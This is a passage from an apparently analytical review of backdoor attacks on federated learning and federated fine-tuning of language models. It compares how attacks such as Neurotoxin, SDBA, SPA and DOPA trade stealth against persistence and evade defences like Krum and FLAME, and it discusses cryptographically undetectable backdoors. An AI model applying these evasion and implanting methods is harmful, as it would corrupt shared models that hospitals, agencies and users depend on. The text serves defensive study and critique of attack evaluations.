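The successful defences made the model less accurate. With eight attackers and no defence, clean accuracy was 84.6 percent, between 5 and 10 percentage points higher than with the three successful combinations. Part of the loss came from rejecting honest updates. With eight attackers, Krum alone was 79.9 percent accurate. Fine-tuning lowered that to 76.0 percent, but raised the accuracy of Multi-Metrics by about a point. On non-IID data, the three combinations reached only 70 to 74 percent. Fenaux and colleagues call the loss minimal, but an operator may disagree, especially if no attack occurs.

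The server also needs some clean data. The researchers used 2,000 images, or 4 percent of the training set, which is slightly less than one client holds. They found that more data helped little. They suggest getting the data from a trusted client, a public source or volunteers. Getting it is easier for a group of hospitals with one trusted member than for a keyboard app whose users have not agreed to share their messages.

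These tests count a defence as successful if it keeps the attack success rate below 50 percent. With Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked on 35.5 percent of triggered inputs. An attacker who could make three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 73 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.645³ ≈ 0.73. That risk may be acceptable for a photo album, but hardly for a fraud detector. If the threshold were 20 percent, only the combination with FLAME would have counted as successful on CIFAR-10.

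These results support the conjecture but do not prove it, because another attack might still succeed. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an attack that is optimal against the anvil is also optimal against the combination, because the attacker wants the largest deviation that gets through in both cases. They describe no separate attack that anticipates the fine-tuning. Their argument works only if deviation alone determines whether a backdoor survives removal. If the backdoor's location in the model also matters, two attacks with the same deviation could have different outcomes.

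### The same deviation in different weights

In the two-weight example, honest clients raise the first weight by 1 and leave the second alone. The malicious updates (1, 2) and (−1, 0) both have a deviation of 2, but the backdoor from (1, 2) should last much longer. It sits in the second weight, which honest clients don't change, whereas (−1, 0) lowers the first weight, which they keep raising.

Neurotoxin avoids the weights that honest clients change most. Fenaux and colleagues class it as a small-deviation attack, although they do not report its measured deviation. In most of the original tests it far outlasted the ordinary attack, which suggests that a lasting backdoor does not require a large deviation. Zhang and colleagues used norm clipping in all those tests, with the lowest cap that did not interfere with ordinary training. Both attacks therefore faced the same limit on update length,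 so that limit cannot explain why Neurotoxin lasted longer.

The choice of backdoor can also improve both stealth and persistence. In the 2018 word-prediction tests, planting "pasta from Astoria is delicious" required an update about 53 units long. Replacing "is" in the trigger with the much rarer word "tastes" reduced this to 27 units, and replacing the ending "delicious" with the more common "amazing" reduced it to 37. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also report that backdoors with common triggers or rare endings tended to fade sooner, so the choices that shorten the update also seem to make the backdoor last longer. They did not measure how long each of these variants lasted.

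An attacker who takes part in many rounds can also build up a backdoor from small updates. In one of Zhang and colleagues' larger tests, one of the 100 clients in each round was malicious, for 150 rounds. The ordinary backdoor then lasted 56 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 154, although each malicious update made up only a hundredth of its round's average. The deviation of a single update is therefore a poor guide to the total change an attacker can make this way.

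Larger deviations are easier to detect if a server measures only distance, although unusual honest clients make attackers harder to distinguish. But a server can also check other properties of an update. AlignIns, a defence that Fenaux and colleagues describe but did not test, checks whether an update's largest entries raise or lower the same weights as those of most clients. An update that avoids the weights everybody else changes could stand out on this test even if its deviation is small. Zhang and colleagues tested a different detector, which compresses updates and checks how well it can reconstruct them, but it did not stop their attack. They attribute this to the attacker's use of realistic training data.

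An attacker who can change only the size of an update must therefore give up some persistence to gain stealth. One who can also choose where in the model to make the update, which trigger to use or how many rounds to attack may gain persistence without a larger deviation, though this might leave different traces.

### Noise in the unused weights

Weights that honest clients seldom change protect a backdoor only as long as nothing else changes them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on word prediction by having the server add a small amount of random noise to all the weights. The noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan by 41 percent, from 70 rounds to 41, but the ordinary attack's by only 24 percent, from 17 to 13. Neurotoxin still lasted about three times as long.

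The proposed explanation is that honest updates already disturb an ordinary backdoor in every round, so a small amount of noise adds relatively little disturbance. Neurotoxin's backdoor sits in weights that honest updates change less, so the same noise adds proportionally much more.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that either backdoor fails after a fixed total amount of disturbance, which adds up steadily over the rounds. Without noise, the ordinary backdoor uses up 1/17 of that total in each round, and with noise it uses 1/13. The noise therefore accounts for 1/13 − 1/17, or about 1.8 percent of the total per round. If it cost Neurotoxin the same amount, its backdoor would last

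1 / (1/70 + 0.018) ≈ 31 rounds

The measured lifespan of 41 rounds is somewhat longer than that, so the noise seems to have done slightly less damage to Neurotoxin in absolute terms. The comparison covers a single trigger, and real disturbances do not simply add together. Still, it shows how equal noise can shorten the better-protected backdoor's lifespan more, both in rounds (29 against 4) and proportionally.

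A defender can add noise without finding the backdoor or knowing which weights carry it. Noise also works under secure aggregation, because the server can add it to the combined update. But enough noise to remove the backdoor completely may also harm performance on the main task, as it did in the 2018 tests.

### Surviving honest clients and surviving a defender

The claim that a stronger imprint is harder to erase combines two forms of persistence. Neurotoxin provides evidence about how well a backdoor survives honest rounds after the attacker has left, while the fine-tuning results in *Hammer and Anvil* provide evidence about how well one survives deliberate removal. *Hammer and Anvil* does not measure how long its backdoors would survive honest rounds without a defence.

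When Fenaux and colleagues tested Neurotoxin with eight malicious clients, its success rate was between 3 and 4 percent against each of the three best defence combinations. Its ability to persist through honest training therefore did not help it there. But the test does not show which part of the defence stopped it. The server may have rejected the updates before they reached the model, in which case there was no backdoor for fine-tuning to remove.

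A more informative test would plant an ordinary backdoor and a Neurotoxin backdoor with the same deviation and the same initial success rate, then fine-tune both models on the same clean data. If only the size of the deviation matters, the two backdoors should fade at about the same rate. If its location matters, Neurotoxin's should last longer, because clean fine-tuning probably changes many of the same weights as honest training. Adding noise or resetting the least-used weights, as Wei and colleagues do to erase a departed client's data, could reverse the result.

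### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptographers have studied whether any efficient test, not just existing ones, could find a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a model. They prove results about both stealth and persistence, so their work might seem to show that a backdoor can have both.

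The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether a few details of each input, such as the last digits of a requested loan amount, form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the model gives whatever output the company has chosen. Otherwise it behaves normally.

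A customer who can only query the model has practically no chance of finding an input on which it differs from a clean one. This is called black-box undetectability. A customer who can read the weights may recognise the component that checks signatures, and so learn that the model has a backdoor, but still cannot find an input that triggers it.

The second construction meets a much stronger condition, white-box undetectability, which means that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all its weights and training data. It applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company follows the prescribed training method exactly but draws these numbers from a specially constructed distribution. Telling this distribution from the usual one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

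### A proof of persistence

The 2022 paper also proves that any neural network can be made completely resistant to gradient descent, the method used for almost all training. The proof places three copies of the network side by side, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, so the other two still agree and the final output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever the training data or the loss. In the expansion of the backdoor loss, the honest gradient h is zero, so both terms vanish and the backdoor does not weaken.

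However, by the same argument, the model cannot learn anything else. If a server sent it to honest clients, they would all return updates of zero, which would be easy to notice. A more practical version makes only the signature-checking component resistant. Ordinary inputs contain no valid signature, so with suitable activation functions they produce no gradient in that component, and the rest of the model can continue to learn.

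The theorem also covers only gradient descent. Noise changes all three copies at once, so the majority vote no longer guarantees the same output, and a defender who recognised the component could delete it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved persistence for the signature backdoor, whose component may be visible to someone who reads the weights. They left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training of the whole network. *Hammer and Anvil* and the 2022 proofs therefore use both "stealth" and "persistence" in different senses.

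*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implemented one of the white-box constructions but also did not test whether the backdoor survives further training.

### Do the proofs apply to many trainers?

The company in these proofs builds the whole model and delivers it finished. In federated learning, the server fixes the network's structure, so a client cannot add a component, and averaging mixes the client's update with everyone else's. The proofs also compare only finished models, so they do not guarantee that the update needed to install the backdoor would look normal. They therefore do not refute the argument that averaging creates a trade-off for a malicious client.

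They are more relevant to whoever supplies the initial model. Suppose a malicious server creates the random first layer, freezes it, and lets honest clients train only the final layer. In the second construction, the secret trigger reverses the sign of every feature the random layer produces, which reverses the final decision whatever the final layer has learned. The guarantee holds for any efficient way of training that layer, subject to a technical condition, so federated training should not erase the backdoor. The guarantee would no longer apply if the clients also trained the first layer.

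Having several parties can also help the defender. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several servers generate the random numbers jointly, using a protocol that keeps the numbers random if at least one server is honest. No single server could then choose a first layer with a hidden trigger.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to deep networks, again with a frozen random first layer and a trainer who controls the randomness. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. If the layer compresses its input enough, even an observer with unlimited computing power could distinguish such a model from a clean one only slightly better than by guessing. They also report a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box constructions and credit its discovery to Miranda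 Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does, so a backdoor can be undetectable without giving its owner any special power.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) also assumes an attacker who supplies the whole model. It hides a backdoor under random noise in the final layers of ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. The paper proves that no efficient test can tell the result from a clean model with similar noise, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of finding sparse patterns in random data. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on at least 93 percent of triggered inputs, but clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more in some set-ups than in others, so provable stealth did not make the backdoor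 reliably persistent.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a client that can only poison its data cannot install a trigger rule that is practically impossible for others to learn. If poisoned examples teach the rule to the model, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the trigger about as well.

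This would cover a compromised phone in Google's newer Gboard system, which uploads data instead of updates, if the phone influences training only through the labels of its examples. It does not cover a client that sends arbitrary changes to the weights. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, which honest clients and servers normally lack. Kaneko's result concerns learning the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

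### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if detection is impossible, a defender can try to make any backdoor harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The method comes from older research on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, a user can pick a random number, such as 57, and ask the program for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57. The correct answers are 77 and 73, which the user then asks the program to add, giving 50. If the three calls fail independently, all of them are correct about 61 percent of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Corrupting the answer for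 20 + 30 doesn't help an attacker, because the user never asks for it directly.

The 2024 paper applies this to machine-learning models that are accurate on average but may have a backdoor. Its method replaces a suspicious input with several random-looking ones and combines the model's answers. The attacker cannot corrupt the answers to all such inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. The 2022 paper proposed averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, which fails if the attacker has also corrupted the answers to all nearby inputs.

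The defence needs only to query the model, so a federated server could use it with secure aggregation. It would not matter which client planted the backdoor or how hard the backdoor is to remove from the weights. But the proofs require the true labels to have a known mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, so that the defence can work out the answer for one input from the answers for others. The paper does not show that the labels of photographs or the next words in people's messages have such a structure.

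## Attacks designed for both goals and what their tests show

Several attacks published since 2023 try to make a backdoor both stealthy and persistent by choosing where to put it or which trigger to use. Some confine the backdoor to a small part of the model, others make malicious updates or features resemble honest ones, and one of the newest chooses the trigger and the weights together. Some backdoors lasted 900 rounds or more after the attacker stopped participating, but most of the studies measured only one of the two goals carefully, and the longest-lived backdoors use triggers that may also fool a model nobody has attacked.

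### A few layers

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each with its own weights. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) swapped layers between a clean and a backdoored copy of a small image classifier. The backdoor stopped working when they replaced one particular layer of the backdoored copy with its clean counterpart, while replacing any other layer made little difference. Putting the backdoored version of that layer into the clean copy was also enough to give it the backdoor. They call such layers backdoor-critical and found small sets of them in larger networks too.

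An attack that changes only these layers leaves most of the update similar to an honest client's, which should make the attack harder to detect. The backdoor could also last longer, but only if honest clients rarely change the same layers.

The evidence on stealth is strong. On non-IID CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one, accepted 10 percent of the updates from an ordinary attack and 91 percent from the layer attack. It accepted only 34 percent of the honest updates. A control experiment tested stealth separately from the backdoor's success. When the researchers poisoned the same number of non-critical layers, FLAME still accepted 98.5 percent of the malicious updates, but the attack success rate on one network was 3 percent instead of 84 percent.

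Zhuang and colleagues' main experiments do not test what happens after the attacker leaves. They also concede that their method may not work with greatly enlarged updates if the server uses a strict distance-based defence. The attacker therefore gives up the 2018 technique of planting a backdoor in a single round and needs repeated chances to contribute.

Choe, Park and colleagues (2025), in *SDBA*, found a reason to doubt that critical layers are also durable ones. In a small word-prediction model, the layer that took up the backdoor most readily also lost it quickly, so they added a second layer that lasted better in combination. Their attack joins this choice of layers to Neurotoxin's principle of avoiding the weights that change most. The table gives lifespans in rounds on the small model, with a threshold of 50 percent:

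| Defence | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 49 | 61 |
| Norm clipping | 61 | 107 |
| Weak random noise | 25 | 25 |
| FLAME | 55 | 62 |
| Norm clipping and Multi-Krum | 0 | 13 |
| Weak random noise and Multi-Krum | 46 | 78 |

The paper's formula measures lifespan from the first malicious update, but its text measures it from the last, and the text must be right. Without a defence, the ordinary attack's success rate fell below 3 percent after 36 rounds. If those rounds were counted from the first update, the drop would have come while the 100-round attack was still under way.

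SDBA lasted longer than Neurotoxin against five of the six defences, though by only 7 rounds against FLAME. On GPT-2, a larger language model, SDBA lasted 565 rounds without a defence, compared with 391 for Neurotoxin and 355 for the ordinary attack. Changing the model therefore made much more difference than changing the attack. SDBA worked best on GPT-2 when it avoided no weights inside the chosen layer, so Neurotoxin's principle gave no advantage there.

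The method leaves its own trace, because the update is exactly zero wherever the attacker changes nothing. Choe and colleagues acknowledge that a server could check for these zeros. They argue that honest updates can also be sparse late in training and that the attacker could disguise the zeros, but they test neither the check nor the disguise.

Choosing layers by trial quickly becomes impractical, since each additional layer doubles the number of combinations, and a network with 20 layers has more than a million. *POLAR* (2025) chooses them with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train only selected layers and also clip the changes, so that the malicious model is no further from the others than an honest one. The strongest claim for the approach comes from *Persistent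 and Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Layerwise Model Poisoning* (NeurIPS 2025), which reports that even an attacker who takes part only briefly can plant a lasting backdoor this way in both image and language models while evading advanced defences.

Confining a backdoor to a few layers may make it easier to remove. In Xu and Koffas's tests, backdoors that depended on a few units were easy to prune. A layer contains many units, so this result applies only loosely to layers, but a malicious update can resemble an honest one and still substantially change the finished model.

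### Passing for an honest client

Yang, Yan and colleagues (*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, 2025) limit the size of the malicious update in every layer rather than choosing layers. They measure that size against the most recent change in the shared model, which every client can calculate and which mostly reflects honest training.

Suppose the shared model last moved by 4 units in one layer and 0.1 in another, and the malicious update is 6 units long in the first and 0.1 in the second. Shrinking the whole update by a third would match its total length to that of the shared model's last move, but would also weaken the second layer's update, which was already small enough. Scaling each layer separately would shrink only the first layer's update.

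On one CIFAR-10 network protected by FLAME, the server accepted 90 percent of the malicious updates whether the attacker shrank the whole update or each layer. The backdoor worked on 46 percent of triggered inputs when the attacker shrank the whole update and on 97 percent when it shrank each layer. The two attacks were equally stealthy by this measure but differed greatly in strength, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between stealth and strength.

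Four defences that reject outliers accepted the attack's updates more often than honest ones. In one test, Multi-Krum accepted 68 percent of the malicious updates and 38 percent of the honest ones. This is probably because honest clients with unusual data send updates far from the centre, while the attacker always aims for the centre. A server that keeps records might be able to flag clients whose updates are accepted far more often than average, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. In a system with millions of phones, few clients return often enough for such records to be useful.

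Alignment can help a backdoor persist indirectly, because limiting an update's length gets more malicious updates accepted while the attacker is active. The limit does not in itself protect the backdoor from later training. The experiments show only the indirect benefit, because the attacker never leaves. Even when it attacked once every five rounds, it kept strengthening the backdoor.

Resemblance in the model's internal features is more directly linked to persistence. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the malicious model to give triggered pictures nearly the same features as real pictures of the target class. A detector that looks for a separate cluster of features should then find none, and honest training on the target class should reinforce the backdoor instead of erasing it. Chameleon and BadCLIP++ rely on the same effect. SPA also searches for a trigger pattern that already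 pushes the current shared model towards the target class.

SPA reached a success rate of at least 98 percent on three image datasets, both with no defence and against each of six defences, using one malicious client among 100 that was selected about ten times. The persistence test used three malicious clients and continued training for 900 rounds after the attack, and SPA's success rate stayed above 90 percent throughout. A3FL, which also optimises its trigger, lasted about as long, while the success rates of four attacks with fixed triggers fell quickly.

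These results seem to come more from the optimised trigger than from feature alignment, which the paper credits. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, an ordinary attack with a fixed trigger succeeded 67 percent of the time. SPA succeeded 68 percent of the time with feature alignment but no trigger optimisation, and 99.9 percent with both. These figures measure the attack's strength, so alignment might still help it persist, but the main experiments do not test that separately.

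It is also suspicious that Multi-Krum and FLAME held all four fixed-trigger attacks below 1 percent on CIFAR-10, while both attacks with optimised triggers stayed above 95 percent. Perhaps the optimised triggers need only a small change to the model, which is easier to hide. But Dao and colleagues found that such triggers can also work to some extent before any poisoning. Zhu and colleagues describe their trigger as exploiting a "natural backdoor" in the shared model, but their main results do not include its success rate on an unattacked model.

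### A trigger that works on a clean model

The missing measurement exists for a similar attack, *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Honest clients with different data pull the shared model in different directions, so a trigger that works on the current model may fail after a few rounds. The attacker imitates this variety by training several copies of the shared model in different ways, then looks for one trigger that works on all of them. Such a trigger should last longer and require less change to the model, which already tends to respond to it.

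The attacker controls one client in 100 and can attack for 50 rounds. The server draws ten clients at random each round, so it selects the malicious one about five times. On CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data, the attack's success rate was above 99 percent against ten of twelve defences, using the looser setting where the researchers tried two. The rate was 43 percent against Krum and 46 percent against FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes from trusted data. Against two of the other defences, it stayed close to 100 percent for 2,000 rounds.

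Qin and colleagues found that in some runs Krum rejected every malicious update, so the attacker had no influence on the model, but the trigger still worked on 40 to 50 percent of inputs. They then tried an optimised trigger on a model trained without any malicious client, and it succeeded 50.4 percent of the time.

Krum and FLTrust may therefore have stopped the backdoor completely. The attack success rates against them, 43 and 46 percent, look like partial failures but are lower than the trigger's success rate on the clean model. With the usual threshold of 50 percent, the trigger would also have an unlimited lifespan without any attack, as long as the clean model stayed the same. Qin and colleagues suggest defending against such triggers by making the model itself more robust to them.

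This does not explain all of DOPA's results. A rise from 50 percent to nearly 100 suggests that the malicious updates planted a backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, the success rate was under 1 percent with Krum and 78 percent with plain averaging, so most of the effect there must have come from the attack. All the experiments used a single random seed, so the figures don't show how much results vary between runs.

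### Choosing the trigger and the weights together

An attacker who optimises only the trigger doesn't control which weights store the backdoor, and honest clients may soon change those weights. Choosing only the weights can also fail, because they may not be able to learn the backdoor, as with Neurotoxin's larger masks.

CTO-VPA, an attack presented at ICML 2026 in *Coupled Trigger Optimization and Vulnerable Parameter Alignment for Persistent Backdoor Attacks*, chooses its trigger and the weights that store the trigger's effect together. It looks for a trigger whose effect on the model's features can be stored in weights that change little under repeated averaging. Suppose one trigger needs three weights, two of which honest clients keep changing, and another needs three that they don't change. A joint search can find the second trigger, while a method that fixes its trigger in advance may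 already have chosen the first.

In principle this serves both goals. The backdoor would last because honest clients' training seldom disturbs it, and the update could be small because the trigger suits the weights that carry it. The paper reports that the attack lasts longer than earlier ones on several datasets and under several defences, without reducing ordinary accuracy. To show that the joint search is responsible, an experiment would have to compare it with the same two steps done independently.

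### Sparse and continuous poisoning

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack with a natural trigger. Four agencies train a shared model to spot assaults, robberies and other incidents in surveillance videos. One malicious agency labels incidents filmed in low light as normal. Its update changes only the weights that have moved least, as in Neurotoxin. Someone who later commits a robbery in low light may escape detection without tampering with the camera.

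The researchers compared an attacker who sends poisoned updates continuously for a time with one who sends them only occasionally, which they call a sparse attack. With plain averaging, the sparse attack lowered accuracy on ordinary videos by an average of 1.7 percentage points during the attack, and the continuous attack lowered it by 7.5. On the test set of 380 videos, that is about 6 extra mistakes for the sparse attack and 29 for the continuous one. The continuous attack's success rate peaked at an average of 77 percent, compared with 57 percent for the sparse attack.

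The study's only criterion for stealth is that accuracy falls by less than 5 points, a limit the researchers chose because honest training already causes swings of 2 or 3 points. Nobody inspected the updates, and the server used no defence. An update that is zero for all but a small share of the weights could be easy to pick out among only four updates.

The paper's most striking result concerns persistence. At the smallest mask, the strictest limit on which weights the attacker may change, the sparse backdoor took 250 rounds to settle below a 25 percent success rate. The continuous one took 53. Kaur and colleagues conclude that continuous poisoning creates a strong backdoor that fades fast, while gradual poisoning embeds one that resists dilution. The full results do not support such a general rule. The table shows the rounds needed to settle below 25 percent, with plain averaging and with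 FedProx, a training method that keeps each client's model close to the shared one:

| Mask | Sparse, averaging | Continuous, averaging | Sparse, FedProx | Continuous, FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 250 | 53 | 110 | 198 |
| Second | 127 | 81 | 134 | 90 |
| Third | 58 | 70 | 84 | 92 |
| Fourth | 55 | 95 | 160 | 179 |
| Largest | 111 | 110 | 109 | 120 |

With plain averaging, the sparse backdoor lasted a mean of 120 rounds and the continuous one lasted 82. Without the smallest mask, the means are 88 and 89, so that one configuration accounts for the entire difference. With FedProx, the continuous backdoor lasted longer at four of the five masks, including the smallest.

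These numbers are sensitive to the threshold. At the third mask with plain averaging, the sparse backdoor's success rate settled below 25 percent after 58 rounds, yet the paper also reports 312 rounds after the attack in which it was at least 25 percent. Both can be true only if the rate can rise above the threshold again after settling, and the paper does seem to judge settling over windows of 20 rounds. The success rate was evidently hovering near the threshold, where a small difference in level or a little noise can shift the crossing by a hundred rounds. The two kinds of attack were much closer when measured by the number of individual rounds at or above 25 percent, which averaged 336 for sparse poisoning and 301 for continuous.

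Kaur and colleagues do not report how often a clean model misses incidents in low light. Incidents are harder to see in the dark, so even an honest detector must miss some of them, and each miss counts as a success for the attacker. If a clean model missed 20 percent of incidents in the dark, a backdoor whose success rate settled at 25 percent would account for only 5 points, and one that settled at 20 percent would be gone. The researchers take the long tail of their curves as evidence that honest training cannot remove the backdoor, but the tail could equally come from the detector's ordinary weakness in the dark. Testing a model trained on the same data without the attacker would show which explanation is right.

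The early results are more convincing. The peak of 77 percent is well above the error rate of any detector worth using, so the attack clearly had an effect, but it didn't stay that strong. With the smallest mask and plain averaging, the success rate was 50 percent or more in only 3 rounds after the sparse attack and 5 after the continuous one.

### What the studies measured

| Attack | How the study tested stealth | Defences | After the attacker left | Did the defender adapt? |
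|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical layers | Accepted updates, distance from other updates | Seven, including FLAME and Multi-Krum | Not in the main tests | Yes, with a layer-by-layer defence |
| SDBA | Getting past defences, accuracy | Multi-Krum, clipping, noise, FLAME and two combinations | Above 50% for 13 to 107 rounds on the small model | Discussed only |
| Gradient alignment | Accepted updates, distance from other updates | Eight, including FLAME, Multi-Krum and Multi-Metrics | Not tested | No |
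| SPA | Getting past defences, accuracy, plots of features | Six, including FLAME, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold | Above 90% for over 900 rounds | No |
| DOPA | Accuracy | Twelve, including Krum, FLAME and FLTrust | Near 100% for 2,000 rounds under some defences | No |
| STAIN-FL | Accuracy | None | 53 to 250 rounds to settle below 25% | No |

The two studies with the best evidence of stealth counted how many malicious updates the server accepted, but their main experiments provide no evidence of how long the backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves. SPA and DOPA report the longest-lasting backdoors, but both use triggers that may partly work on a model without a backdoor. SDBA comes closest to testing both goals together because it measures lifespans with defences in place, and its lifespans on the small model are the shortest of the three attacks optimised for persistence.

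The last column matters because defenders change what they look for once an attack is published. Only Zhuang and colleagues report testing their attack against a defence that takes their method into account, in this case one that examines updates layer by layer. The attack still succeeded at least 52 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent in several other tests. DOPA adds its own clipping rule, but the limit is based on the updates in each round and doesn't adapt to the attack.

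An obvious further test would use the successful defense combinations from *Hammer and Anvil*, which add fine-tuning to FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics. The main experiments on SPA, DOPA and gradient alignment use such rules without fine-tuning, so getting past FLAME alone is no evidence that these attacks would get past FLAME with fine-tuning.

### From simulations to deployed systems

Most of these experiments simulate 100 clients, and the server selects ten each round. A single malicious client therefore supplies a tenth of the updates in any round it joins. DOPA's attacker is selected about five times, which adds up to half a round's updates.

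In a real deployment, the Japanese Gboard model was trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each. That makes 19.5 million places shared among 8.5 million phones, so an average phone took part 2.3 times. With equal weights, such a phone would contribute about 0.00035 of a round in total, some 1,400 times less than DOPA's attacker. To control 1 percent of the phones, the same share as in DOPA, an attacker would need 85,000.

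Fixed participation can hide a similar assumption. SDBA's word-prediction test has 8,000 clients, and one of the ten clients chosen in every attack round is malicious. If the server chose at random, a single malicious client would appear about once in 800 rounds, and the attacker would need 800 clients to average one per round. Yang and colleagues also guarantee the attacker a place in their main test, but they add a test in which the server draws clients at random from a population that is 2 percent malicious, and their attack still works well there.

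Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) made the best-known criticism of such assumptions in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They argued that an attacker on a production system with many devices could realistically control only a very small share of clients, far less than most research assumed. Under those conditions they found federated learning highly robust, even with simple defences that add little overhead. But they studied attacks meant to ruin the model's accuracy for everyone. A backdoor has to change the output only on triggered inputs, which may take less influence, so their result casts doubt on the simulations but doesn't prove that backdoors would fail.

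One response is to look for easier ways to control clients. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) accept that compromising a large share of genuine clients is unrealistic in a system with millions, so they let the attacker add fake ones. The attack then depends on how well the operator checks who is joining. It also aims to reduce general accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. Another response is to need fewer clients. SPA and DOPA plant backdoors with one client in 100, which is a real advance on attacks that need ten but still far from one phone in several million. Newer benchmarks still assume unrealistically large shares, and in the language tests of *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues gave the attacker a tenth of all clients.

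Timing also favours the attacker in these studies. SPA's attack starts after 2,000 rounds of training, DOPA's starts from a pre-trained model, and SDBA's starts once the model has stopped improving. Backdoors planted early faded faster in the 2018 tests, so the long lifespans are weak evidence of how long a backdoor would last if the attacker joined early.

The way researchers divide the data among clients can change which defence looks best. In Qin and colleagues' tests with one malicious client and mildly uneven data, A3FL had a success rate of 99 percent under plain averaging and 11 percent under Krum. With extremely uneven data, it had 17 percent under plain averaging and 71 percent under Krum. Greater variety among honest updates made the attack much weaker under plain averaging, but it also made the malicious update harder for Krum to distinguish. These divisions are artificial, because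 researchers use a random formula to distribute the classes of a standard image collection. Real clients also differ in other ways, such as their cameras, their habits and how often they are online.

*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) points out that secure computation can hide every client's update from the server. The disguises in these papers would then be unnecessary, but persistence would matter as much as before.

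The objection about scale is weaker for small groups of organisations. In STAIN-FL, the compromised agency is one of four clients, takes part in every round and holds 38 percent of the training data. Four clients are also too few for Krum. The standard simulation with 100 clients is a poor fit for both phone networks and small groups of organisations, because it gives one client far more influence than a phone would have and far less than a hospital or police force would.

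## Federated language models, decentralised fine-tuning and merged models

Joint fine-tuning of a language model typically involves a small group of organisations, such as hospitals, rather than a large network of phones. Experiments usually have between 10 and 25 participants. The participants start from a trained model and fine-tune it on documents that they are not allowed to pool. Most of this work is instruction tuning, which trains the model on pairs of requests and good answers. Besides changing a label, a backdoor in such a model can make it add a malicious link to its answer, refuse a harmless request, or comply with a harmful one.

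### Low-rank adapters

Large language models have billions of weights, so the participants seldom train all of them. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. In place of a weight matrix W, the model uses

W + (α / r) × B × A

B is a tall matrix with r columns and A is a wide matrix with r rows, where the rank r is small. The scaling factor α is fixed. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 4, B and A together hold 32,768, or about 0.2 percent as many.

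In federated instruction tuning, clients send only the adapter factors A and B, and the server averages each factor across clients (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *ProtegoFed*). Averaging the factors separately is not the same as averaging their products. Suppose each factor is a single number and the scaling factor is 1. If one client has B = 2 and A = 3, and another has B = −2 and A = −3, both adapters add 6 to the weight, but the averaged factors are both 0 and add nothing. Real clients start each round from the same adapter, so their factors rarely differ this much. Still, two adapters can have the same effect with very different factors, so an inspector who compares the factors directly may see differences that have no effect on the model. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the products B × A when applying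 an existing detector to adapters.

If clients can change only the adapter, any backdoor they insert must be in the adapter. If the original model is clean, deleting the adapter removes the backdoor, along with everything else the model learned from the clients. The attacker also has fewer weights to choose from, and honest clients are training the same ones. This may leave fewer suitable weights for attacks like Neurotoxin, which put the backdoor in weights that other clients barely change.

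A small adapter can still hold a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a model that flags prompts containing hidden malicious instructions. A single party did the training, with no averaging. At rank 16, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave a 100 percent attack success rate, with clean accuracy of about 95 percent. At rank 8, the same number of poisoned examples gave a 53 percent success rate, and clean accuracy hardly changed. A defender might therefore choose a low rank, although an attacker could probably compensate with more poisoned examples.

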